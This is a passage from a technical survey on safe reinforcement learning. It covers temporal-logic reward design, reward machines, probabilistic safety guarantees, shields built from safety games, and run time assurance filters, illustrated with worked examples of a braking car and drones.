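Hand-written rewards also contain arbitrary numbers. Li and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach a goal without touching two obstacles, and they wrote two conventional rewards for comparison. One gave 5 points for being within 0.2 of the goal and −2 for being inside an obstacle. The other subtracted a multiple of the distance to the goal and added a multiple of the distance to each obstacle, so it kept rewarding the arm for moving away from obstacles that it had already cleared. The formula for the same task is

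◇□(d_g < 0.2) ∧ □(d₁ > r₁ ∧ d₂ > r₂)

where d_g is the distance to the goal, d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the obstacles' centres, and r₁ and r₂ are the obstacles' radii. Every number in it has a physical meaning, and nobody has to decide how many points a collision is worth.

### Robustness as the reward

The simplest way to train on a formula is to use its robustness as the reward. But standard algorithms expect a reward after each action, based only on the current state, whereas robustness depends on the whole run. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system at x = 2 that must exceed x = 3 before a deadline. With one step left, it has to head straight for the target, but with the whole mission ahead, it can go elsewhere first. When a formula has nested time operators, the best move also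 depends on the past. For example, if a robot must visit regions A and B every three minutes, its best move depends on where it has been in the last three minutes.

Aksaray and colleagues handle this by changing both the state and the reward. The new state is the sequence of the last τ states, where τ is long enough to evaluate the inner part of the formula. For a ten-minute mission with visits every three minutes, the sequence has to cover three minutes, not ten. Each sequence then has its own robustness, but the outer "always" still takes the minimum over all of them, while Q-learning, the algorithm they use, maximizes a sum. They therefore replace the minimum with an approximation:

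min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log( e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ) )

The expression inside the logarithm is a sum with one term per step, so each step can contribute its own reward. A larger β makes the approximation more accurate. For the example car that accelerates for one second and then brakes, the exact robustness of the distance requirement is 2.6. The approximation gives 2.08 with β = 1 and 2.57 with β = 5.

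The drawback is that the number of possible states grows quickly with the length of the position sequence each state stores. On a grid of 100 cells, where a robot can stay put or move in four directions, there are up to 2,500 sequences of three positions and about 195 million sequences of ten. The method therefore suits requirements with short time windows.

Li and colleagues avoid the larger state by scoring only complete runs. Their algorithm tries a batch of runs and gives each a weight proportional to e^(ρ/η), where ρ is the run's robustness and η is a constant that the algorithm computes. It then moves the policy toward the weighted average of the actions. Suppose the example car tries three ways of approaching the obstacle from 30 m at 10 m/s, and η is 5.

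| Run | Robustness of "always distance at least 2" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 18 | 85% |
| Coast for one second, then brake | 8 | 11% |
| Accelerate for one second, then brake | 2.6 | 4% |

The next policy will mostly brake immediately. But every action in a run gets the same weight, so the learner needs many runs to discover which actions mattered. Li and colleagues used 4,000 runs for the reaching task and 10,000 for a task with several goals in a fixed order. The controllers trained on robustness learned faster and satisfied the formulas by a larger margin than those trained on conventional rewards. This comparison favours the controllers trained on robustness, because robustness was also the measure of success. Li and colleagues also used the method on a real Baxter robot, which learned to place a piece of toast by combining a reaching motion with the timing of its gripper.

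### What the worst term hides

The robustness of the arm's formula is the smaller of a score for reaching the goal and a score for avoiding the obstacles. Suppose each obstacle has a radius of 0.5 and the arm ends a run at a distance of 1 from the goal. The goal score is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Even if the arm passes through the centre of an obstacle, the obstacle score is −0.5, so the robustness is −0.8 whether or not the arm collides. Collisions therefore do not lower the robustness early in training, when the arm is still far from the goal.

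Defenders of robustness rewards reply that a smooth approximation solves this problem because every term then affects the result. With β = 1, the arm's score is −1.09 if it clears the obstacles by 0.3 and −1.35 if it goes through the centre of one. The approximation never exceeds the true minimum, so a positive score still proves the run met both requirements. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) proves that smoothed robustness gives guarantees similar to the original's and reports much faster learning.

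Smoothing does not help with mixed units. The usual fix is to divide each signal by its operating range, but during training the ranges then act much like the hand-chosen weights that the formula was supposed to replace.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021) call the mismatch of units well known. They trained neural networks to control the rotation of a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a 28-gram quadcopter. In some tests it flew through wind gusts or with one motor limited to 80–100% of its maximum command. They compared more than 16,000 combinations of algorithm, network and settings. They used STL formulas to score the finished controllers, but did not train on robustness.

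They kept the formulas out of training because existing methods enlarged the state too much, needed approximations or worked only with Q-learning. They planned to try STL rewards next on the most promising designs. The formulas still gave them one exact standard for comparing thousands of controllers whose training rewards did not reliably indicate flight quality.

### Automata that track progress

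A robot that must visit A and then B doesn't need to remember its whole route, only whether it has already visited A. An automaton can store this fact. It is a small machine with a few internal states, and it changes state when certain facts become true. The controller trains on pairs (s, q), where s is the physical state and q is the automaton's state. When the physical state changes to s′, the automaton moves to

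q′ = δ(q, L(s′))

where L(s′) is the set of facts that are true in s′ and δ is the automaton's transition rule. Researchers call the combined system a product MDP.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, with A in cell 1 and B in cell 5. The automaton starts in q₀, moves to q₁ when the robot reaches A, and then to q₂ when the robot reaches B. The robot earns a reward of 1 on entering q₂ and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows the best move and the expected discounted reward in each combined state.

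| Cell | q₀: A not yet visited | q₁: A visited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | The automaton moves to q₁ | Right, 0.73 |
| 2 | Left, 0.66 | Right, 0.81 |
| 3 | Left, 0.59 | Right, 0.90 |
| 4 | Left, 0.53 | Right, 1 |
| 5 (B) | Left, 0.48 | The automaton moves to q₂, and the task is complete |

In cell 3, the best move is left before the visit to A and right afterwards, so a policy that always makes the same move in the same cell could never complete the task. The automaton only triples the number of states, however long the corridor is, whereas a record of recent positions would have to go back as far as the visit to A.

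A reward machine is an automaton that gives rewards as it changes state. In the corridor, the only reward comes at the end, so on a larger map an untrained robot might never find it. Engineers can add a bonus of γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) to each step, where Φ is a number they assign to each automaton state. If Φ is 0.5 in q₁ and 0 elsewhere, the robot earns 0.45 for reaching A, loses 0.05 for each further step in q₁ and loses 0.5 on reaching B. After discounting, the bonuses sum to zero over a complete run, so they reward the robot early for reaching A without changing the best policy.

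### When the best-paid policy fails the task

Rewarding completion works for tasks that end, but some requirements, such as "keep returning to the charging station", continue indefinitely. For these, an automaton accepts a run based on which of the automaton's states occur infinitely often, and converting that condition into a reward proved difficult.

Sadigh and colleagues published the first such method in 2014, using a Rabin automaton. The automaton has a list of pairs, each with a good set and a bad set of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run enters the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. The learner trains on one pair at a time, with a reward for good states and a penalty for bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy can meet the requirement with certainty, then for a suitable pair and a large enough penalty, every policy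 that maximizes the reward will also meet it.

Hahn and colleagues disproved this in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with a counterexample whose requirement needs two pairs. Two pairs can cause trouble if, for example, chance sends a robot into the east or west wing of a building, and the robot can satisfy only the first pair in the east and only the second in the west. If the reward comes from the first pair, all behaviour in the west may earn the same reward, so a policy can maximize the reward and still violate the requirement there.

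Hahn and colleagues also showed that even a single set of good states can cause problems if the learner maximizes average reward. For example, a robot may have two options:

- Option 1 traps the robot forever with probability 0.4, and otherwise lets it stay in a good state at every step.
- Option 2 never traps the robot, but lets it reach a good state only at every tenth step.

Option 2 always meets the requirement to keep returning to a good state, while option 1 meets it only 60% of the time. But option 1 has the higher average reward, 0.6 per step compared with 0.1, because the average measures how often the robot visits good states, not whether it keeps visiting them.

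Later methods correct this by changing the discounting. The learner earns a small reward r in each good state and multiplies future rewards by 1 − r there and by 1 − r² in other states, so waiting reduces the return very little. With r = 0.01, option 1 has an expected return of 0.60 and option 2 about 0.92. As r shrinks, each option's return approaches its probability of meeting the requirement.

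According to Manganaris and colleagues, researchers also replaced Rabin automata with limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which need only one set of good states. For a requirement such as "eventually stay in the region forever", these automata require a guess about when the final stay has begun. The learner makes this guess by taking an extra action, and it learns when to take that action during training.

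### Reward machines with clocks

These automata have no clocks, so they can't directly handle an STL deadline such as "within 30 steps". *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) adds clocks. When an event starts a deadline, the machine adds an entry with its own clock to a list, which is part of the policy's input. The machine starts with a total weight of 1 and divides it equally whenever a run has to meet two obligations at once. At each step the reward is r times the weight in accepting states, so the largest possible total is 1.

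Bozkurt and colleagues also make the conditions gradual, so that the reward reflects the safety margin. In their example, a robot must stay between positions 3 and 5, or return within one time unit whenever it leaves. At 3.1, which is 0.1 inside the edge, the machine counts the robot as 60% inside and 40% outside. Half of that 40% moves to a new entry with a running clock, and the other half stays where it was. The reward for that step is 0.08 instead of the full 0.1.

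They tested the method in simulation on a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. Each task used one position signal x, scaled to suit the machine, and had three requirements:

- Reach x > 3 and later x < −3.
- After each visit to either region, return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps.
- Always stay between −6 and 6.

The comparison methods trained on robustness and either received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x or used a recurrent network, which learns which past information to keep. Every method used the learning algorithm PPO for 400,000 steps, and Bozkurt and colleagues repeated each experiment five times.

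Without the 30-step deadline, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100% and beat the comparison methods everywhere except on one robot arm, where they were competitive. With the deadline, the comparison methods did much worse, while the reward machine still reached optimal or nearly optimal rates. A version with true-or-false conditions satisfied the formula about as often, but usually by a smaller margin.

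An episode lasts 500 steps, so the policies that received 500 past values had all the information they needed and still did poorly. But the reward machine changes both the memory and the reward, and no experiment combined its memory with robustness rewards, so the results don't show which change improved performance.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A lower return is hard to interpret because the machine divides its weight between obligations, so a run that misses one deadline may lose only half of its remaining reward even though it has violated the formula. The experiments also used a single discount factor of 0.99 instead of the two in the proof. The list held at most 50 entries, and a requirement that starts many deadlines at once could fill it.

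### Requirements with a stated probability

A policy with high expected robustness can still be unsafe. Suppose one policy keeps the example car 20 m farther from the obstacle than required in 90% of runs and hits the obstacle in the rest, for a robustness of −2. Its average robustness is 17.8. A policy that always stops 3 m farther away than required averages 3, so maximizing expected robustness selects the policy that crashes in 10% of runs. Bozkurt and colleagues give this reason for maximizing the probability of satisfying the specification instead.

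Hand-written rewards have the same weakness as robustness rewards. The robustness of a single run still shows whether that run met the requirement, so engineers can train on robustness and then count how many runs succeed. Other methods include the required probability of success in the training problem itself.

Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, treat the formula as a constraint that must hold with a chosen probability in every training episode, including the first. They add the time to the product of system and automaton. Before training, their algorithm then removes every action that could leave too little time to finish. Let d be the number of successful moves needed, k the number of moves left, and ε the highest probability that a move goes wrong. If a failed move sets the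 system back by at most one step, the probability of finishing is at least

Σᵢ C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(k−i), for i from 0 to ⌊(k − d)/2⌋

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i moves fail. With ε = 0.1 and four successful moves needed, the bound is 0.89 with six moves left but only 0.59 with five. If the required probability is 0.7, the algorithm forbids any exploratory action that might lead to the second situation.

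In a test on an 8-by-8 grid, a simulated drone had to collect a package, deliver it to one of two places and return to base, with 20 steps for each stage. It earned rewards for monitoring certain cells on the way. With a required probability of 0.7, the drone completed the delivery in 85.3% of 400,000 training episodes. Ordinary Q-learning with a reward for completing the delivery succeeded in 35.8%, because it failed so often early in training. The drone also learned to switch to the delivery place that let it collect more monitoring rewards.

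The guarantee requires knowing in advance which moves are possible and which outcomes have a probability of at least 1 − ε. This takes much less knowledge than a full model, but the guarantee no longer holds if the wind blows the drone off course more often than ε allows. A 70% success rate may be acceptable for deliveries but not for avoiding collisions, and requiring a higher rate gives the controller less freedom to explore.

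Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, also require a stated confidence in the result. In one of their tasks, a simulated agent follows a randomly moving particle and must respect a limit on close approaches in at least 85% of episodes, with 98% confidence. They use Bayesian model checking, which starts by treating every probability of satisfying the limit as equally likely and updates this belief after each episode. After s successes and v violations, the belief is a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, and the confidence is the probability that a value drawn from it exceeds 0.85. Reaching 98% confidence takes 24 episodes if none has a violation, or 36 if one does. With a 99.9% requirement instead of 85%, the same confidence would take about 3,900 episodes without a violation.

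The confidence also sets the balance between reward and violations during training, much as the Lagrange multiplier does in a CMDP. Below 98%, the learner only tries to reduce violations. Above 98%, it gives reward a growing share of the weight, which reaches half at 99%. In the particle task, the agent's success rate settled just above 85%, but some intermediate policies still failed the requirement. The method doesn't keep the learner safe during training, and the confidence it computes then is unreliable because it combines episodes from many policies. Belzner and Wirsing therefore freeze the policy and check it again with new episodes.

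Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from a controller that is already safe. They test it with small random changes to its commands, let a learner choose changes of the same size, and then test the learned controller. Their mobile robot had to reach a goal and turn in a prescribed direction whenever it was about to meet an obstacle. The learned controller never violated the STL formula in 50 random simulated runs. As in statistical model checking, 50 runs without a violation give 92.3% confidence that the controller satisfies the formula at least 95% of the time. Krasowski and colleagues also ran it on real robots.

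However, the learner could make only very small changes, of at most 0.002 m/s to the speed and 0.01 radians per second to the turning rate. The average performance score rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, a difference that is probably too small to distinguish from chance with 200 runs.

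## Shields that block unsafe actions, computed from a finite model

Krasowski and colleagues' robot stayed safe because its learner could barely change a controller that was already safe. A shield gives the learner much more freedom because it blocks only the actions that could lead to a safety violation. To identify them, it checks each action against a safety model, which describes the system and its surroundings.

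The main argument for shields is that nobody has to analyse the neural network. If a small model shows which actions are safe in each state, any policy restricted to those actions is safe in that model, regardless of the network's size. A shield remains valid after further training, unlike a proof about the network or random test runs. It can also protect the system during training, starting with the first episode, when the policy still chooses actions almost at random.

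The safety model can be much simpler than the task. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, whose safety model can leave out the temperature and the destination because neither affects whether the drone hits a building. The learner still uses the destination to earn its reward. The example car's model needs only the distance, the speed and the effects of the three accelerations.

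### Blocking before or after the choice

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. For example, if a car's only safe action is to brake at −5 m/s², a pre-shield gives the policy only that option. With a post-shield, the policy may choose +2 m/s², which the shield replaces with −5 m/s².

Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms, including PPO, have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, but someone has to choose how to replace unsafe actions. The replacement could be a fixed action such as braking, the safe action closest to the original, or the safe action that the policy ranks highest. Replacing actions can also interfere with learning, because the algorithm may attribute a reward to an action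 that was never executed.

### The safety game

To find the safe actions, engineers treat control as a game on a finite set of states. The controller picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome that the model allows. This is the same kind of game as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The algorithm works backward from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Add every state in which, for each available action, the environment has some response that leads to a dangerous state.
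3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In symbols, with T(s, a) for the set of possible next states,

D₀ = the unsafe states

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ { s : for every action a, T(s, a) contains a state in Dᵢ }

The remaining states form the winning region, from which the controller can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions.

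In the car example, only the car can act, so the calculation is easy to follow. At 12 m/s, the car is unsafe if it is less than 2 m from the obstacle. It travels 9.5 m during one second of full braking, so the first round adds every distance below 11.5 m to the unsafe set. The car is then moving at 7 m/s and travels another 4.5 m in the next second, so the second round raises the limit to 16 m. It travels a final 0.4 m before stopping, so the third round raises the limit to 16.4 m. Further rounds change nothing at this speed. For any speed, the result is the invariant d ≥ 2 + v²/10 from the theorem-proving example.

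The next table applies the shield to the run in which the car accelerates for one second and then brakes. Each entry is the room left after the action minus the distance the car would then need to stop. The shield blocks every action with a negative entry.

| Time (s) | State | Accelerate (+2) | Coast (0) | Brake (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m, 10 m/s | 2.6 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 19 m, 12 m/s | −15.6 | −9.4 | 2.6 |
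| 2 | 9.5 m, 7 m/s | −8.6 | −4.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 5 m, 2 m/s | −1.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

At 19 m and 12 m/s, coasting would bring the car to 7 m from the obstacle, with 5 m of room but needing 14.4 m to stop. Accelerating would be worse. Braking would bring it to 9.5 m at 7 m/s, with 7.5 m of room and needing only 4.9 m to stop. The shield therefore allows only braking. At 3 s the car is slow enough to coast again.

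The basic STL monitor reported a coasting car's violation only when the car hit the obstacle. The shield would make that car brake at 1 s, when braking can still prevent the collision.

A shield can't help a car that starts outside the winning region, such as one 20 m away travelling at 15 m/s. Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement where possible, or choosing a fallback action such as braking or landing.

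The same method handles deadlines if the state includes a clock. Suppose the car must stop within 5 s and is still moving at 7 m/s after 3 s. It needs 1.4 s to stop, so coasting for another second would leave too little time. The shield makes it brake even if the obstacle is far away. A shield can't enforce a liveness property such as "the drone eventually arrives", but it can keep the drone out of states where arrival is impossible, such as those with too little battery to get there.

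This kind of shield blocks an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. The learner can therefore still use every policy that is certain to be safe in the model, including the best one. But the shield may be too cautious, because it guards against unlikely events as strictly as likely ones. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' demonstrations, the model assumes that a second drone is trying to cause a collision. The shield then works however the second drone flies, but it may block routes that would be dangerous only if that drone's pilot were hostile.

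### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe. If a car's brakes may fail at any moment, a shield based on a worst-case model treats failure as certain and blocks all driving. A probabilistic shield uses the probability of failure and allows a limited risk. It usually calculates this risk over a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because even a very rare failure becomes almost certain over unlimited time.

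Let Rₕ(s) be the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps of state s. It equals 1 if s is unsafe, and R₀(s) is 0 for every other state. For longer horizons,

Rₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Rₕ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The sum for a particular action a is the risk of taking a now and then behaving as safely as possible. The shield allows a if this risk is at most a chosen limit ε.

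Suppose the example car's brakes fail in 1% of the seconds in which the controller uses them, and the car coasts instead. From 30 m at 10 m/s, the risk over the next ten seconds is about 2% if the car accelerates first, 1% if it coasts first and 0.01% if it brakes at once. If the risk limit is 1.5%, the shield blocks acceleration and allows coasting and braking.

In another of Könighofer and colleagues' demonstrations, wind has a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course in each cell of a grid. With a limit of 3% or 5% over 20 steps, the drone learned to fly between two buildings, slightly farther from the walls than it did without a shield. With a limit of zero, it had to fly around the buildings.

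### How small risks add up

The limit applies to each decision separately, which is a serious gap because risk can accumulate across decisions. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that makes four decisions in a row. Each time, action A is safe, and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.1.

At the first decision, the shield allows B because the system could choose A from then on and keep the total probability of reaching a bad state at 10%. As long as the system has not reached a bad state, the shield allows B at the second, third and fourth decisions for the same reason. A policy that always chooses B therefore reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, even though each decision met the 10% limit. With 20 decisions, the total would be 88%.

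Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge the problem but accept it because the alternatives have drawbacks. A shield that never allowed B would be safe here, but the same rule could block every action in other systems. A shield that remembered earlier risks would tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

Goodall and colleagues describe a fairly simple way to keep track of them. The shield starts with a risk budget equal to the limit and allows only actions whose risk is within the remaining budget. After each step, it subtracts the action's risk and adds the lowest possible risk from the state the system actually reached. In the four-decision example, the first B uses up the 0.1 budget. The minimum risk from the next state is zero, so the budget stays at zero and the shield blocks B from then on, which keeps the total risk at 10%, as required.

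In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that when the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no shield can guarantee the limit without restricting some acceptable policy. Their proof uses only five states.

In one example, wind carries a drone to the left or right of a building with equal probability. On either side, the drone can take a safe detour or a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side crashes in half of all flights, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it on both sides always crashes. When the drone is on the left, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done on the right. Blocking the left shortcut therefore interferes with an acceptable policy, while allowing the shortcut on both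 sides permits the policy that always crashes.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have behaved as safely as possible wherever chance didn't take it. It allows both shortcuts, so it does not guarantee the limit.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those other situations. It guarantees the limit but blocks both shortcuts.
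- A saturated shield allows as much as it can without breaking the guarantee. Here, it could allow the left shortcut and block the right one, or the reverse.

To approach a saturated shield, their algorithm starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the policy's attempted actions and adds each one if even the worst policy that the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order matters, since an early addition may rule out a more useful one later. The algorithm can also run during operation, but it can update the shield only at the end of an episode. Updating after every step would allow unsafe policies, because the shield would again be adapting to the one path that the system took.

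The table shows some of their results for policies trained to ignore safety. The classical shield allows only the safest actions. The fixed-margin shield allows any action whose risk is not much higher than that of the safest one. Each entry gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the policy's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task | States | Limit | No shield | Classical | Fixed margin | Built from logs |
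|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 797 | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Small drone delivery | 1,859 | 5% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 5.0%, 26% |
| Large drone delivery | 87,000 | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

Fixed-margin shields sometimes work well, but they are unreliable. In the power management task, the fixed-margin shield blocked nothing and the policy exceeded the limit almost tenfold. In the large delivery task, the fixed-margin shield met the limit and was less restrictive than the shield built from logs. The new shields needed less than 500 megabytes of memory and handled at least 700 queries per second, which is fast enough for most of the controllers in the verification competition.

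Goodall and colleagues describe another way around the drone problem, in which the learner divides up the risk in advance. Before the wind acts, the learner might assign a risk of 100% to the left side and 0% to the right, for an average of 50%. The shield then enforces that division. Every policy meets the limit, and the best acceptable policy remains available. However, learning is harder because the learner must choose a risk level for every possible next state as well as an action.

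### Turning a continuous system into a finite one

To apply the safety game to a real car, engineers divide its possible distances and speeds into a grid. All the states in a cell share one entry in the shield. An action is therefore safe in a cell only if every state it could lead to, from anywhere in the cell, lies in a safe cell.

This makes shields computed from coarse grids very cautious. Suppose the example car's grid has cells of 1 m by 1 m/s, with separate cells for a stationary car. At 19 m and 12 m/s, the car shares a cell with cars moving at almost 13 m/s. After a second of braking, the shield must account for a car between 8 and 9 m away at 7 to 8 m/s, and a second later for one between 2 and 3 m away at 2 to 3 m/s. Such a car may be unable to stop in time, so the shield classifies the original cell as dangerous and blocks the acceleration that leads to it. The car would actually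 stop 4.6 m from the obstacle. With cells of 0.1 m by 0.1 m/s, the shield would allow the acceleration, but the grid would have 100 times as many cells.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that builds such shields for hybrid systems. In one example, a player must hit a bouncing ball often enough to keep it from coming to rest. The player decides every 0.1 s whether to hit, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 m up. The tool computed the shield in 218 s on a grid of 1.43 million cells. Neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so a second program merged them into 2,972 rectangular regions, small enough for an embedded device.

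Better coordinates can help even more. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its mechanical energy and speed instead of its height and speed, 1,300 cells were enough and the computation took 5 s. For the example car, the useful coordinate would be d − v²/10, because the boundary of the winning region is the line where it equals 2.

For a general hybrid system, no algorithm can decide exactly which cells are reachable from which others. Uppaal Coshy estimates this by simulating from a few points in each cell, so it may miss a rare outcome, and the resulting shield is not proven safe. Brorholt and colleagues tested the finished ball controller in 10,000 runs and found no violation, which gives 99% confidence that the probability of a violation in a two-minute run is below about 0.05%. Engineers can leave variables out of the grid to save time, but leaving out one that matters can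 make the shield unsafe.

### Limits on how fast things change

Physical systems often have limits on acceleration, which strains materials, and on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which can injure passengers. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) extend the safety game to such limits. Their model records only positions, so the shield has to calculate speed from two successive positions, acceleration from three and jerk from four. They prove that a limit on the k-th rate of change requires a shield that remembers the last k positions, and that in some systems no shorter memory is enough.

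These limits can also affect earlier decisions. Suppose the example car's acceleration may change by at most 5 m/s² from one second to the next. After accelerating at +2, it must coast for a second before braking at −5. Coasting for a second from 19 m and 12 m/s would make a violation unavoidable, so the shield must now block the initial acceleration, which it previously allowed.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with k. Cano and colleagues reduce it by solving the limits in order, so that the calculation for acceleration skips every history that already breaks the speed limit. For a vehicle on a grid of about 57,000 positions, with limits up to the fourth rate of change, this method cut the computation time from 48 s to 19 s on a laptop. On a grid of about 65,000 positions, it finished in 24 s, while the direct method couldn't finish within a minute. When they raised the vehicle's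 top speed on the larger grid and loosened some of the limits, neither method finished in time.

### Calling the shield only where the policy may be unsafe

Some shields run a logical solver at every step, which is slower than looking up an action in a table. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured the slowdown for policies that steer a simulated particle around obstacles. With a shield that enforced 1,000 formulas, each episode took 31 to 40 times as long to compute, though the shield changed only 5 to 11% of the actions.

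Their solution is to find out in advance where the policy is safe without help:

1. Split the policy's possible inputs into regions, and use sampling to estimate which regions contain no unsafe decision.
2. Use a neural network verifier to check the regions that appear safe, and reclassify any in which it finds a counterexample.
3. Merge the unsafe regions into larger blocks, so that checking whether an input lies in one is quick. In the particle task, there were about 60,000 regions before merging.
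4. Optionally, simplify the description of the blocks with a logical solver.
5. During operation, call the shield only when the input lies in one of the blocks.

Merging may put some safe inputs into an unsafe block, which adds time but does not reduce safety. In the particle task, the shield was active in 29 to 45% of steps, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. In a robot navigation task, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification in the navigation task, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

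The experiments also support using a shield. The five best particle policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. In longer tests without a shield, collision rates were between 0.2 and 0.6%.

However, this approach loses one of a shield's main advantages, because engineers have to analyse the network itself. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster and must be repeated whenever the policy changes, so the method suits a finished policy better than one that is still learning. It also works only for networks that a verifier can handle.

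### Tools and the size of the model

Until recently, using a shield in reinforcement learning took a lot of programming. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that connects the shield generator Tempest to Gymnasium, the standard interface for learning environments. The engineer supplies a model, a requirement such as "do not reach an unsafe state within 15 steps", and a risk limit. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then filters actions as the policy learns. MASA-Safe-RL, a library by Goodall and colleagues, also includes shields that keep a risk budget.

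TempestPy compares each action's risk with a fixed limit, so small risks can add up, as in the four-decision example. If the limit is zero, the problem doesn't arise.

The engineer still has to write the model and a function that translates sensor readings into the model's states. A companion library, MiniGridSafe, generates models automatically, but only for simple grid worlds with features such as slippery tiles and hostile characters. Pranger and Könighofer plan to generate models in a similar way for a robotics simulator. They acknowledge that Tempest is restricted to small state spaces because it lists every state individually.

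Könighofer and colleagues put the largest models that shielding can handle at billions of states. As with the Hamilton-Jacobi grids, that is only enough for four or five variables at 100 points each. A quadrotor has far too many variables unless engineers can find a much simpler model that still captures the danger. The recent experiments used smaller models, from 15 states to 1.43 million cells.

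One way to handle larger systems is to split the model. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides a problem with imperfect sensors into parts and computes their shields in parallel. Another way is to analyse only the next few steps while the system is running. According to Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, this method has no guaranteed limit on its computing time. It suits systems that can safely pause until the analysis finishes, but not a car travelling at 12 m/s.

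Shields are lightweight mainly because their models leave out the neural network and everything about the task that doesn't affect safety, which Jackson and Wing called partiality in modelling. The analysis usually covers every state and every possible outcome of the remaining model, so it is full verification of a much smaller system. Uppaal Coshy is lightweight in its analysis too, because it relies on sampled simulations. Both approaches still require someone to write the model. A policy that drives from camera images is no harder to shield than one with two inputs, if something else measures the distance and speed that the shield needs.

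## Backup controllers and safety filters for continuous systems

A shield that lists every state becomes too large once a system has more than four or five variables. Control engineers usually describe the safe states with a formula instead, or simulate an emergency manoeuvre from the present state to see whether it would still work. In this approach, which they call run time assurance (RTA), a primary controller proposes a command, and a filter passes it on, changes it or replaces it before it reaches the brakes or motors.

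*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that such a filter, like a shield, works with any primary controller, including a human pilot. These filters also handle continuous commands. The example car can now choose any acceleration between −5 and +2 m/s² and updates its choice every 0.1 s.

### Admissible states and safe states

The admissible set contains every state that meets the requirement at this moment. For the car, it is every state with d ≥ 2. A car 3 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s is in this set, but it is about to crash. The safe set is smaller. Like a shield's winning region, it contains only states from which the system can stay admissible forever, and for the car it has the boundary that the safety game found:

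h(d, v) = d − 2 − v²/10 ≥ 0

There are two ways to check whether a state is in the safe set.

An explicit check evaluates an inequality such as h ≥ 0, which takes almost no time, but someone has to find h in advance. A barrier certificate uses the same kind of function offline to prove that one particular controller is safe, whereas the filter uses it online with any controller. Hobbs and colleagues warn that for complex systems, the available methods often find a safe set much smaller than the largest possible one.

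An implicit check uses a backup controller and a backup set instead of a formula for the whole safe set. The backup set is a small group of states in which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. To check a state, the filter simulates the backup controller from it and accepts the state if every simulated state is admissible and the last one lies in the backup set. The car's backup controller brakes fully, and its backup set consists of the states in which the car is stationary at least 2 m from the obstacle. From 17 m at 12 m/s, the simulated car brakes for 2.4 s and stops 2.6 m away, so the state is safe.

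A small backup set is usually easy to find. For example, an aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can circle at a constant altitude, and a spacecraft can follow an orbit around its target that uses no fuel. However, the simulation checks the path only at discrete times, and its forecast becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

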